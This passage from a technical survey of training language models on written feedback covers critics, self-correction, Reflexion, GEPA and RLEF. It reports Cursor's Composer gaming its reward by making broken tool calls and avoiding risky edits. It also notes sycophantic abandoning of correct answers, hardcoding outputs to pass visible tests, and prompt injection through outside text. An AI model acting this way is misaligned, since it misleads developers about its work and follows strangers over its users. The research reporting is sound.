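| Jin and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Simulated verdicts of WildChat users | 46.3 | 52.0 |
| Jin and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | AlpacaEval 2, general instructions | 34.7 | 35.2 |
| Liu and colleagues, Vicuna-7B | MT-Bench, short questions | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| Liu and colleagues, Vicuna-7B | WildBench, long and detailed requests | 28.0 | 23.4 |
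| Liu and colleagues, Mistral-7B | WildBench, long and detailed requests | 51.7 | 31.8 |

The comments improved results on the simulated verdicts and the short questions, and made almost no difference on AlpacaEval 2. They worsened results on WildBench's detailed requests, even though those come from the same source as the WildChat conversations. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes, which is unhelpful when the request already states everything the user wants.

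Where comments helped, their share of the total gain varied. Llama started at 32.5 on the simulated verdicts. Rewriting from scratch added 13.8 points, and reading the comments added another 5.7. Vicuna started at 6.09 on MT-Bench, where rewriting from scratch added 0.29 and reading the comments added another 0.48. Using a reward model to remove poor rewrites increased the gain from Jin and colleagues' method on their user-based test from 2.5 points to 23.4.

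In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained on how each follow-up message changed the model's own word probabilities, without the rewriting. After training on 14,000 conversations selected for feedback, Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score rose from 49.3 to 51.9. With 14,000 random conversations, the score rose only to 50.7, and the model's score on hard mathematics and coding questions fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

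Model judges may miss some of the benefit of written feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) took the planted errors that Gemini 3 Flash had repaired only when given a comment, and asked a stronger model to choose between the repaired and unrepaired answers. It chose the repaired answer only 54.6% of the time, apparently because it gave too much weight to style. On real conversations the figure was 34%, though the automatic check for successful repairs agreed poorly with human annotators there. This bias could hide gains in studies that ask a model which of two rewrites is better. It's a less convincing explanation for Mistral's 20-point deficit on WildBench, where the questions are new and the result doesn't depend on noticing one particular repair.

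### Cursor's account of training on its users' reactions

A company with many users can collect their reactions continuously. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Cursor, which makes a code editor. Users work with the current version of Cursor's coding model, Composer, and software converts their reactions into rewards. Cursor then updates the model's weights, checks the new version for regressions and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the training data comes from the version being trained.

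The company reports that this training increased the share of Composer 1.5's edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. The method reduces each reaction to a score, which discards any explanation the user gives.

Composer also learned to exploit two gaps in the scoring. The system originally discarded any example in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so Composer began to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail and avoided a negative reward. Later it started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed that the editing rate was falling and changed the reward.

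### Annotators and model critics

Careful human criticism is slow. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python took about 50 minutes to review one short piece of code, and they still missed many bugs.

OpenAI researchers trained a critic called CriticGPT to do the same job. Contractors planted subtle bugs in code and then rated critiques of it, which gave them a known bug to check each critique against. The researchers trained a reward model on the ratings and used it to train CriticGPT with reinforcement learning. CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than the contractors did, but it also reported more problems that were trivial or didn't exist. Contractors who edited its critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and made fewer false claims.

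Critics that make more claims find more real bugs and invent more false ones, so a detection rate means little without the rate of false alarms. The newest large benchmark of bug finding, from Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, allows an estimate of both. It contains 2,457 bugs from 20 software projects, all present in January 2025 and fixed by the projects' maintainers over the next 18 months. Ten models searched the old code, a few files at a time. (When asked to audit a whole project at once, agents found less than 1% of the bugs.)

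The best run found 20.8% of the listed bugs. At most 8.1% of any model's reports matched a listed bug, but the list is incomplete, and most of the other reports were also correct. A panel of language models, told to trigger each reported bug, confirmed about 85% of the reports it could decide on. For three weaker models, the share was 64% to 73%, so roughly a third of their reports were false.

The models also reported more arithmetic errors and unhandled extreme values, such as the empty list in our example, whereas maintainers more often fixed code that didn't handle a type of input it was supposed to support. A developer who trains on model critiques will therefore get many true comments about a rather narrow range of faults.

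The reports are cheap to produce. The best run cost \$1,185 for 8,285 reports, or 14 cents each, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 15.2% of the bugs at 1.5 cents per report. These figures don't include the cost of checking the reports.

Asking a model to criticise its own work is cheaper still, but the model has the same blind spots when it criticises as when it writes. Tayal and colleagues report that this makes self-correction worse, especially in smaller models. In 2026, Don-Yehiya and colleagues found a related pattern when Gemini 3 Flash compared repaired and unrepaired answers by another model. Gemini chose correctly 87.7% of the time for errors it could fix unaided, and 72.2% for errors it could fix only with a comment.

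### What wrong feedback does

Suppose a critic wrongly blames line 2 in the five-line puzzle. A learner that trusts every comment rules out the correct version of that line and can never find the solution. Language models don't follow feedback that strictly, but they sometimes give up a correct answer because someone objects to it.

Whether criticism helps overall depends on how often this happens. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right at first. The critic flags a share $r$ of the wrong answers, and the model repairs a share $c$ of those. The critic also flags a share $f$ of the right answers, and the model spoils a share $g$ of those. Accuracy improves only if

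$$(1-a)\,r\,c \;>\; a\,f\,g$$

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 80 of them right. The critic flags 10 of the 20 wrong answers, and the model corrects 6 of them. The critic also flags 8 of the right answers. If the model replaces 7 of these with wrong answers, accuracy drops to 79%, but if it replaces only 2, accuracy rises to 84%.

The condition becomes harder to meet as the model improves. If whichever of these two models is less likely to change its answers starts with 95 right answers and has the same critic, criticism corrects 1.5 answers on average and spoils 2.4. A critic that was useful early in training can therefore become harmful later, even if the critic itself hasn't changed.

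One remedy, used in *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026), is to treat whatever the system infers from a comment as provisional and keep it only if further attempts don't contradict it. On a film recommendation task with 20 attempts allowed, the system succeeded 73% of the time, compared with at most 42% for the prompting methods tested. It also coped better when the researchers corrupted the inferences, as long as its check for contradictions stayed reliable.

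Text from outside can do more damage than a mistaken critic. An agent that reads web pages, files and tool output will sometimes encounter text that a stranger wrote to influence it, in the same form as a genuine error message. The agent may then follow the stranger's instructions instead of its user's, which security researchers call prompt injection. If the agent stores the text as a lesson, it can affect later sessions too. Users can similarly manipulate a model that trains on their messages, and Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't by itself distinguish well-meant feedback from hostile feedback. Developers can limit the harm by having the agent treat outside text as information, not instructions, and by requiring a person's approval before the agent takes any serious action based on it.

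### Testing the critic and the model that listens to it

To test a critic, a developer needs some attempts known to be faulty and others known to be sound. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) uses an interpreter to establish which code is faulty, and reports a false alarm rate with every detection rate. A developer can also fix the false alarm rate and compare how many faults different critics catch. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the critic in *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) caught 38.7% of the cases in which a small model had made up details for a tool call, while a separate judging model of similar size caught 28.3%.

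As with classifiers that recognise success, even a 1% false-alarm rate can be too high when the target cases are rare. If 50 of 1,000 tool calls are wrong, about a third of the better critic's warnings are false.

The model that receives the comments needs its own test, with some deliberately false ones. For the rating function, the set could include these:

| Program | Comment | Right response |
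|---|---|---|
| Faulty | "It crashes on an empty list." | Fix it |
| Corrected | "It crashes on an empty list." | Keep the program |
| Faulty | "The total should start at 1." | Reject the comment and look for the real fault |
| Faulty | The true error message, plus an unrelated request to rename a file | Fix the fault and ignore the request |

The developer should compare how often the model accepts true comments with how often it accepts false ones. Accepting 95% of true comments is little evidence of good judgment if the model also accepts 90% of false ones. Attributing the same false comment to a user, a tool and an expert in turn also helps, because the model may reject it from one source and accept it from another. Training on feedback can raise both acceptance rates together, so the developer should repeat the test after each round.

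## Using written feedback without changing the model's weights

The simplest way to use a comment is to paste it into the prompt and ask for another attempt. If a critic tells a model that its rating function should return `None` for an empty list, the second version will probably do so. The model's weights don't change, so it may make the same mistake again when the comment is no longer in the prompt.

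Most systems of this kind run a loop:

1. The model attempts the task.
2. A test, a person or another model returns a score, a comment or both.
3. The model writes a reflection on what went wrong and what to do differently.
4. The program adds the reflection to the prompt, and the model tries again.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the last step would adjust the weights $\theta$. Here the weights stay fixed, but the policy also depends on a text $m$, so we can write it as $\pi_\theta(a \mid s, m)$. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, accordingly treat the model and its memory together as the policy. The policy update is then a change to the text:

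$$m_{k+1} = m_k + \text{Reflect}(\tau_k, r_k, m_k)$$

Here $\tau_k$ is the $k$-th attempt, $r_k$ is its score, and the plus sign means adding the new reflection to the old text. One failed attempt is enough for an update, whereas GRPO gets no learning signal from a group in which every attempt fails. But nothing controls the size of the update, so a new sentence may change every later action or none of them.

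### Telling a robot what happened

SayCan, the kitchen robot that combined a language model with a value function, gave the language model no feedback on whether a skill had worked. If the robot dropped a can, the model still planned as though the robot were holding it. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) added short reports to the prompt after each action, stating, for example, whether the action had succeeded and which objects were in view.

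In 120 trials in a real kitchen, SayCan completed 30.8% of tasks. Reports of success or failure raised this to 48.7%, and a list of visible objects raised it to 60.4%. The reports helped most when people deliberately made a skill fail. In tasks that combined moving around with handling objects, the success rate with these forced failures rose from 0% to 75%. However, people supplied the lists of objects, so the 60.4% depends on more reliable vision than the robot had.

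A false report of failure makes the robot retry unnecessarily, but a false report of success is worse, because the robot goes on to the next step with the can still on the floor. The language model also sometimes ignored the reports and proposed actions with objects that weren't there.

### Revising a draft with the model's own comments

Inner Monologue's reports came from outside the language model, whereas *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had one model write an answer, comment on it and revise it, for up to four rounds. Each revision prompt contained all the earlier drafts and comments. In one example, the model wrote a loop to add the numbers from 1 to $N$. It then commented that the loop was slow and suggested the formula $N(N+1)/2$, which it used in the next draft.

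The table shows results for GPT-4. The dialogue scores are the shares of judgements that preferred each version, and the other scores are success rates.

| Task | First draft | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue replies | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Sentences that must include 20–30 given concepts | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Making programs faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| School mathematics | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The model could easily identify a dull reply or a sentence that left out a concept, but it rarely found mistakes in its own mathematics. For 94% of the mathematics answers, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. When an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, the gain in mathematics rose to more than 5 points.

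Madaan and colleagues also tested whether the content of the comments mattered. When ChatGPT had to reverse the sentiment of a review, it scored 43.2 with specific comments, 31.2 with generic ones, and 0 when asked to revise repeatedly without comments. When it had to make programs faster, the corresponding scores were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8, so comments added little beyond repeated revision.

### Carrying a lesson into the next attempt

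Self-Refine improves a single answer. In Reflexion, an agent attempts a whole task and, if it fails, writes down a lesson and starts again from the beginning. The agent keeps only the last one to three lessons so that they fit in the prompt.

Shinn and colleagues show one episode from ALFWorld, the text-based household game. In this episode, the agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp.

In its first attempt, the agent searches six drawers before it reaches desk 1, which holds both a mug and a lamp. It picks up the mug, decides it must look for a lamp, and goes to desk 2, which has none. There it tries twice to use the lamp it saw on desk 1. Nothing happens, and the attempt fails.

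The agent then writes a reflection, in which it concludes that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. It notes that the lamp is on desk 1 and plans to go there first next time.

In its second attempt, the agent goes straight to desk 1, takes the mug, turns on the lamp and succeeds.

The reflection's diagnosis was wrong. The order didn't matter, since the agent also took the mug first in the successful attempt. The agent's mistake had been to walk away from the lamp. The reflection helped because it included the lamp's location and the second attempt took place in the same room. In another room, the same sentence could send the agent to the wrong desk.

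The agent solved 130 of 134 tasks, with up to 12 attempts at each. A ReAct agent that restarted without writing reflections stopped improving after six or seven attempts and finished about 22 percentage points lower. The better version used a simple rule to decide when to give up and reflect, stopping if it had repeated an action with the same result more than three times or had taken more than 30 actions.

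Reflexion's best-known result is 91% on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone. The agent wrote up to six tests for each problem, ran its program on them and reflected on any failures. Running the code gave it real information, although it did not see the benchmark's own tests.

The result depended on the quality of the tests the agent wrote. On HumanEval, a program that passed them was wrong 1.4% of the time. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, the rate was 16.3%, and Reflexion scored 77.1%, below GPT-4's 80.1%. Of the programs that failed the tests, 40% on HumanEval and 59% on MBPP were in fact correct.

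Shinn and colleagues removed each part of the method in turn on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust:

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 60% |
| Reflection without tests | 52% |
| Tests without reflection | 60% |
| Tests and reflection | 68% |

Without tests, the agent couldn't tell when its program was already right, and kept editing it. Each difference is only four problems, which is weak evidence on its own, but later experiments found the same pattern.

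Reflexion failed to help in two other cases. StarChat-beta, a weaker open model, solved 26% of HumanEval both with and without it. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, GPT-based agents showed no improvement after four attempts, and their reflections weren't useful. The researchers suggest that the agents needed to try much more varied searches than their reflections led them to.

### Storing skills as code

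A lesson about one room is of little use elsewhere. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, gave their Minecraft agent a memory of programs instead. GPT-4 proposes a task, such as making a stone shovel, and writes code to do it. It then revises the code using three kinds of feedback:

- messages from the game, such as how many more planks it needs;
- errors from the code interpreter;
- a judgement by a second copy of GPT-4 on whether the task is complete, with advice if it isn't.

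In one case, GPT-4 tried to make an "acacia axe". The interpreter reported that no such item exists, and GPT-4 changed the code to make a wooden axe. If the code still doesn't work after four rounds, the agent moves on to another task. If the code works, the agent stores it with a description of what it does. For each new task, the agent retrieves the five programs whose descriptions fit best, and GPT-4 can call them from new code.

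To test whether these skills carry over, the researchers emptied the agent's inventory and put it in a new world with four unfamiliar tasks. The table shows how many calls for new code the agent needed on average in successful attempts, with a limit of 50.

| Task | With stored skills | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 | 36 (succeeded in 2 of 3 attempts) |
| Golden sword | 18 | 30 |
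| Lava bucket | 21 | 27 |
| Compass | 18 | 26 |

The stored programs also helped a different agent, AutoGPT. It completed none of these four tasks without the programs, but completed three of them at least once with the programs. Each task was attempted only three times, so the exact numbers are uncertain. In the main experiment, where Voyager started without any stored skills, it made diamond tools in only one of three runs.

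Code has an advantage over a written lesson because running it again provides another check. Voyager still relied on GPT-4 to decide whether a task was complete, so it could store a program that didn't match its description.

### When a model corrects itself without outside information

If a model can recognise its mistake, why didn't it give the right answer in the first place? Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that several reported successes had used the known answer to decide when to stop. The loop ended as soon as the model was right, so it could never replace a right answer with a wrong one. They repeated the experiments with that help and without it:

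| Model and test | First answer | Known answer stops the loop | Model decides for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |

Each model had up to two rounds of review. Every score in the last column fell because the models changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

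The third column also overstates how much the models learned from their own comments. The common-sense questions have five options, so guessing again up to twice after a wrong answer, without repeating an option, would correct half of the errors on average. That alone would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached with written feedback.

A weak first prompt can make self-correction look better than it is. Self-Refine had raised ChatGPT's score on including required concepts from 44.0 to 67.0, but the first prompt hadn't stated the requirement as clearly as the later ones. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirement clearly in the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8, and the same self-correction lowered the score to 75.1. They also found that taking a majority vote worked better than having several copies of a model debate the answer, scoring 88.2%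 against 83.0% when each method used nine responses.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed research up to May 2024 and reached a similar conclusion. It found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets models correct themselves in general tasks. Prompting alone did work in some unusually suitable tasks, such as those where the answer splits into parts that the model can check separately. Correction also worked with reliable outside feedback, or after training on large amounts of data.

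By this standard, Reflexion's results differ in value. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the program checked each attempt against the known answer, which a user wouldn't have. On HumanEval, the agent got its information by running code, which a user could also do. In ALFWorld, the information came from the game and the stopping rule.

Newer models check their own work more. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to recheck its steps during reinforcement learning, which fits Kamoi and colleagues' finding that training can teach self-correction. Gemini 3 Flash also repaired most of the planted errors in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' 2026 test without receiving any comments. But every answer in that test contained an error, so the test couldn't measure how often the model would change a right answer to a wrong one, which was GPT-4's problem in 2023. More capable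 models therefore need less outside feedback, but these results don't show that self-review is safe to apply to every answer.

### Improving the prompt instead of one answer

The memory in Reflexion applies to a single task. A developer can also use feedback from many tasks to rewrite the instructions that a model receives every time, so that training adjusts the prompt instead of the weights.

*TextGrad* (2024) adapts backpropagation, which is used to train neural networks, to written feedback. Backpropagation starts with the error in a network's output and works backwards to calculate how each weight contributed to it. TextGrad starts with a criticism of the final output, and a language model works backwards through the steps that produced it, writing a comment on each. Suppose one prompt writes a search query, a second summarises the results and a third answers the question. If the answer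 has the wrong date because the summary left the date out, the language model uses the comment on the answer to write a comment on the summary, then uses that to revise the second prompt.

The chain rule gives a real gradient exactly, but a written comment is a model's opinion about what caused a result. The comment can be wrong at any step, and the mistake then passes to all earlier steps. *TextualVerifier* (2025) added a check that splits the reasoning into steps, generates alternatives and takes a majority vote. Accuracy rose from 68.2% to 70.4%, and the check used an average of 5.9 model calls.

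Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, combine written feedback with an evolutionary search. Their algorithm keeps a pool of different versions of the prompts:

1. It divides the training problems into a feedback set and a selection set, and scores the original prompts on the selection set.
2. It picks a version from the pool that is the best on at least one selection problem.
3. It runs this version on three feedback problems and collects the model's reasoning, the scores and any text from the evaluation, such as compiler errors.
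4. A language model reads this material and rewrites one of the prompts.
5. The new version tries the same three problems. If its average score is higher, it joins the pool and the algorithm scores it on the whole selection set. Otherwise the algorithm discards it.
6. When the budget of rollouts runs out, the algorithm returns the version with the highest average score on the selection set.

Step 2 keeps the search from getting stuck. Suppose version A solves problems 1 and 2, B solves only problem 3, and C solves only problem 1. The algorithm drops C because A also solves problem 1. It then picks A two thirds of the time and B one third, in proportion to the number of problems on which each is best. A search that always chose the version with the highest average would never develop B, although only B solves problem 3. On four benchmarks, always choosing the best version gave an average score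 of 54.9, and this method gave 61.3.

The resulting prompts contain fairly specific advice. One starting prompt told the model only to produce a search query from a question and a summary of earlier results. The improved version explains that the second search should find what the first missed. For instance, if the summary gives the population of a small parish and the question asks about the whole region, the query should name the region.

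### What the comparison with GRPO holds fixed

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3-8B. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Before | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several articles) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
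| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA gained 9.6 points on average, compared with 3.7 for GRPO, and used about a sixth as many rollouts. The often-quoted figure of 35 times fewer rollouts includes only the 678 that GEPA needed to find its best prompt on IFBench. GEPA used most of its rollouts to score candidate prompts, not to produce feedback.

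The comparison gives GEPA and GRPO the same model, surrounding program, data and measure of success, but different feedback. On HotpotQA and HoVer, GEPA received a list of the documents that the search had missed, while GRPO received only a score. The large gaps on those two benchmarks therefore reflect both the benefit of changing the prompt and the benefit of richer feedback.

The experimental setup also favored changing prompts over training weights. HotpotQA had only 150 training questions, so GRPO used each about 13 times, and the researchers note that other projects use up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. In the main experiments, GRPO trained only a small add-on to the network, but training all the weights on a version of HoVer left a similar gap between the two methods. GRPO's clear win was on AIME, perhaps because a prompt can explain how to search for documents more easily than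 it can improve a model's mathematics.

Counting rollouts also leaves out some of the compute GEPA uses. It needs extra model calls to write the reflections, and its longer prompts add compute to every later use of the system.

### Keeping every comment

GEPA rewrites a prompt from three examples at a time, while *Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) keeps every comment from the search. It stores the best version so far of a prompt, an image written as code or a molecule written as text. A language model reads that version and the earlier comments, then proposes a new version. An evaluator chooses between the two and explains why. The method keeps the winner and adds the explanation to the comments, even if the new version loses.

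For molecules, the score combined how strongly a simulation predicted that a molecule would bind to a protein with how suitable it looked as a drug. The researchers ran the search on six proteins, with different kinds of feedback:

| Feedback | Average score |
|---|---|
| Comments and verdicts | 9.91 |
| Only which molecule was better | 8.17 |
| None | 8.13 |
| Comments from other comparisons | 7.81 |
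| TextGrad, which used only the latest molecule | 7.89 |

A bare verdict was hardly better than no feedback, and misplaced comments were worse. The comments added 1.74 points, but much of this came from one protein, and the average over the other five was 1.14. They also contained chemical measurements and comparisons with known compounds, so the model received new facts as well as explanations.

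The effect of errors in the comments varied by protein. When Lee and colleagues shuffled a quarter of the comments, the score for one protein fell from 9.62 to 9.14, but the score for another fell from 10.19 to 8.16, about the same as with verdicts alone. On prompts, Feedback Descent beat GEPA in four comparisons and lost in four, so keeping the whole history has no clear advantage there.

### When changing the text is enough

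Changing the text makes most sense when there are few training examples. GEPA used 45 training problems for AIME and at most 150 for the question-answering tasks. Changing the text also suits developers who can't change the weights because they rent the model. With GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA raised the average score on the same six benchmarks from 53.0 to 65.2, and its runs cost \$86 in total. Prompts it developed on Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's score to 62.0, so a developer can sometimes keep a prompt after switching models.

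The third good case is a task where feedback will also be available when the system is in use. A coding agent, for example, can always run its program and read the error message. In an early experiment by Agrawal and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote code for a specialised AMD chip. When it revised each program up to ten times, the programs used an average of 4.25% of the chip's vector-processing capacity. GEPA raised this to 30.52% by carrying lessons from one program to the next and looking up passages of the manual that matched the errors.

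Developers should compare a system that uses written feedback with the same number of fresh attempts, and with a version that receives comments from unrelated tasks. If it does no better, the gain comes from the extra attempts rather than the comments. They should also keep some tasks out of the search, since a prompt can overfit the tasks used to select it.

The model has to process the added text every time it is used. Making a prompt 1,000 tokens longer adds a billion tokens over a million requests. With methods that keep a full history, the model processes more text each round. If each draft and its comment take 500 tokens together, the model processes 500 tokens of history for the first revision and 2,000 for the fourth, or 5,000 over all four.

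Stored lessons can also be false or go out of date. Tayal and colleagues warn that mistakes in poor memories carry over to later tasks, and that finding the right lesson takes increasingly complex retrieval as the store grows. A false lesson can do more harm than one misleading training example, because the model may read it before every attempt. But a person can read and delete the lesson, which isn't possible with a change spread over billions of weights.

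Even true, harmless sentences in a prompt can lower a model's accuracy. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to look for a prompt that would make GPT-5 Mini fail. Adding facts about honey, the Nile and dolphins to the instructions cut its accuracy on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model began ending its answers with the placeholder from the format instructions. An ordinary memory is unlikely to contain such a carefully chosen distraction, but a developer should still rerun the tests whenever the memory changes.

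Deleting the text restores the original policy exactly, because $\theta$ never changed. This makes a bad lesson easy to undo, but the model also loses what it learned from earlier attempts. Keeping the improvement without the text requires training the weights.

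## Training the model on revised answers and on the feedback itself

Before training a model on comments, a developer has to decide whether the finished model will receive them too. A coding agent usually will, in the form of error messages, so it should learn to respond to them. Someone who asks a chatbot for a short story usually wants a good first draft, so the comments collected during training have to improve the answers the model writes without feedback.

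### When feedback will also be available in use

Models don't automatically make good use of a second attempt. Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RLEF*, gave Meta's Llama 3.1 models competitive programming problems. Before any special training, the models often repeated a faulty program even after reading which tests it had failed. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to whole conversations:

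1. The model reads a problem and writes a program.
2. The system runs the program on a few public tests. If any fail, it adds the test output to the conversation and the model tries again, with up to three attempts in all.
3. The system runs the last program on a separate set of private tests. The reward is 1 if it passes everything and −1 if it doesn't. Any reply without valid code costs 0.2.
4. PPO adjusts the weights to earn more reward.

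The private tests are necessary because the output of a failed public test includes the expected answer. If a test shows that the program should print 42 for a certain input, a model scored only on that test could add a line that prints 42 for that input.

The table shows the share of new problems solved with three attempts, either independent of each other or in a conversation with test output.

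| Model | Independent attempts | Attempts with test output |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, before training | 11.8% | 10.5% |
| 8 billion parameters, after training | 9.7% | 16.0% |
| 70 billion parameters, before training | 26.2% | 27.4% |
| 70 billion parameters, after training | 30.3% | 40.1% |

Before training, reading the test output was no better than starting afresh. Afterwards, both models benefited from using the output to repair their programs, but the smaller one did slightly worse than before when writing programs in independent attempts. Fine-tuning the larger model on successful conversations didn't teach it to use the output, and left it at 27.2%.

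Gehring and colleagues tested whether the trained models used the test output by replacing it with output from a faulty program for an unrelated problem. Repairs then succeeded much less often, but the chance that at least one of ten conversations would end in a correct program fell only slightly. So the models had also learned to try more varied programs, which helps even when the feedback is useless.

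Mathematics problems don't come with error messages, so Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, created a teacher by giving a model the reference solution. This is privileged information, which is text that is available in training but not when the trained model is used. The teacher can be the same model as the student, because knowing the solution is enough to find the mistake. The teacher comments on each wrong answer without revealing the right one, and the student receives a reward of 1 if it succeeds within the allowed number of turns and 0 otherwise.

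According to a text search and a judging model, the teacher revealed the solution in 0.3% of cases. But a hint can bring the student much closer to the answer without stating it. In one published conversation, the student's reasoning mentions a hint that the solution might approach 1, and its next answer, $1 + 1/\sqrt{x-t}$, was correct. Before training, the same model gave one wrong formula three times despite specific hints.

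The researchers trained Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in this way on mathematics alone. With a teacher, the trained model nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on a hard mathematics test. The skill also carried over to visual puzzles, programming and linguistics problems, where the model's average success rate with a teacher rose from 31.9% to 38.9%. Ordinary single-answer reinforcement learning left it at 31.9%. On ten interactive tasks without a teacher, such as Wordle and poker, the average score rose from 46.9 to 51.7, though a maze and a puzzle called the Only Connect Wall accounted for about two thirds of that gain.

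In this training, the teacher comments only on wrong answers, so the student never practises defending a right one. Klissarov and colleagues ask whether their method could encourage sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is mistaken. They leave the question to later work. Testing the model with false comments before and after training would show whether the method makes it more sycophantic.

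### Early ways of learning from a teacher's replies

A model that will later work without a teacher has to learn from the content of the teacher's comments. Weston (2016), in *Dialog-based Language Learning*, studied this using questions about short stories and films. In one story, Mary goes to the hallway and then to the kitchen, and the teacher asks where she is. If the learner says "bedroom", the teacher might reply "No, that's incorrect", name the right answer, give a hint or cite a relevant fact. Weston built ten kinds of lesson like this.

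One way to train a model is to have it imitate only the answers that earned a reward. This wastes most of the data when the model is weak. A model that answers 1% of 1,000 questions correctly has only ten answers to imitate, and it ignores every correction it received.

Weston's alternative, forward prediction, trains the network to predict the teacher's reply. The network gives each candidate answer $y_i$ a weight $p_i$ and computes

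$$o = \sum_i p_i\,\big(A y_i + \beta\,[a = y_i]\big)$$

where $A y_i$ is a list of numbers representing the candidate. The term $\beta$ is a learned marker that the network adds only to $a$, the answer that the learner gave. The network predicts the reply from $o$ together with its summary of the question and story.

Suppose the network gives "kitchen" a weight of 0.9 and "bedroom" 0.02, and the learner answered "bedroom". The sum consists mostly of "kitchen" and contains almost none of the marker, so the network can predict "No, the answer is kitchen." If the learner had answered "kitchen", the marker would have a weight of 0.9, and the network could predict a reply such as "Yes, that's right!" The network can make these predictions reliably only if its weights favour the right answer. To answer a new question, it picks the candidate with the highest weight.

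In some conditions, the network learned to answer correctly without any reward. But all the answers in the training data came from a fixed policy, so the network never learned from its own attempts. *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (2016) extended forward prediction to a learner that updates as the teacher replies. It also grouped similar replies and trained equally on each group, so that one common reply wouldn't dominate.

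Once language models could revise their own text, researchers could use feedback more directly by training models on the revised answers. In work from 2022 and 2023, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues had a model revise an answer in response to a comment, then trained it to produce the improved version from the original prompt alone, so that it learned to write the better answer without the comment. This method is called imitation learning from language feedback. The first stage of Constitutional AI does the same with the model's own criticism. With this approach, the model learns only from revisions that are good enough to copy.

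Luo and colleagues' feedback-conditional policy (2025) can also learn from bad answers. It keeps the comment in the prompt but, as Song and colleagues describe it, treats the comment as a goal set in hindsight. The model learns to produce the answer that received the comment, by raising $\log \pi(y \mid x, c)$ for question $x$, answer $y$ and comment $c$. Given "crashes on an empty list", for example, it learns to write the rating function that crashes. After training, the developer puts a favourable comment in the prompt, and the model writes an answer that would deserve it. The method is weak on problems so hard that no attempt has earned a favourable comment, because the model then has to guess what such an answer looks like.

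### What RL from Text Feedback tries to improve

Song and colleagues combined reinforcement learning with training the model on revised answers and training it to predict the critic's comments, an approach they call RL from Text Feedback (RLTF). One of their examples asks for the largest possible sum of the cubes of 1,970 positive integers that add up to 2,007. The model correctly made one number 38 and the others 1, which gives 54,872 + 1,969, but it answered 59,110. A pass/fail reward would be 0, the same as for a nonsense answer. The critic wrote that the method was right but the addition was wrong, and the model's revision gave the correct total, 56,841.

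Let $x_0$ be the problem, $y_0$ the first answer and $c_0$ the comment. The prompt for the revision, $x_1$, contains all three, and $y_1$ is the revision. A developer could train the model to maximise the total reward for both answers:

$$J_{\text{two-turn}} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x_0,y_0) + R(x_0,y_1)\big]$$

But the user will see only an answer to $x_0$, so the aim should be

$$J_{\text{single}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_0)}\big[R(x_0,y)\big]$$

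The difference matters because a model can increase the two-turn total just by getting better at revising. On Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle about which of five people always tell the truth and which always lie, GRPO with the two-turn objective brought revision accuracy to 63.6%. First answers were only 35.2% accurate, slightly below the 37.3% that GRPO achieved without comments.

### Training the first answer on the revision

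RLTF's first method, which the researchers call Self Distillation, samples a revision with the comment in the prompt and then trains the model as though the comment had never been there. Its update is

$$A \; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x_0)$$

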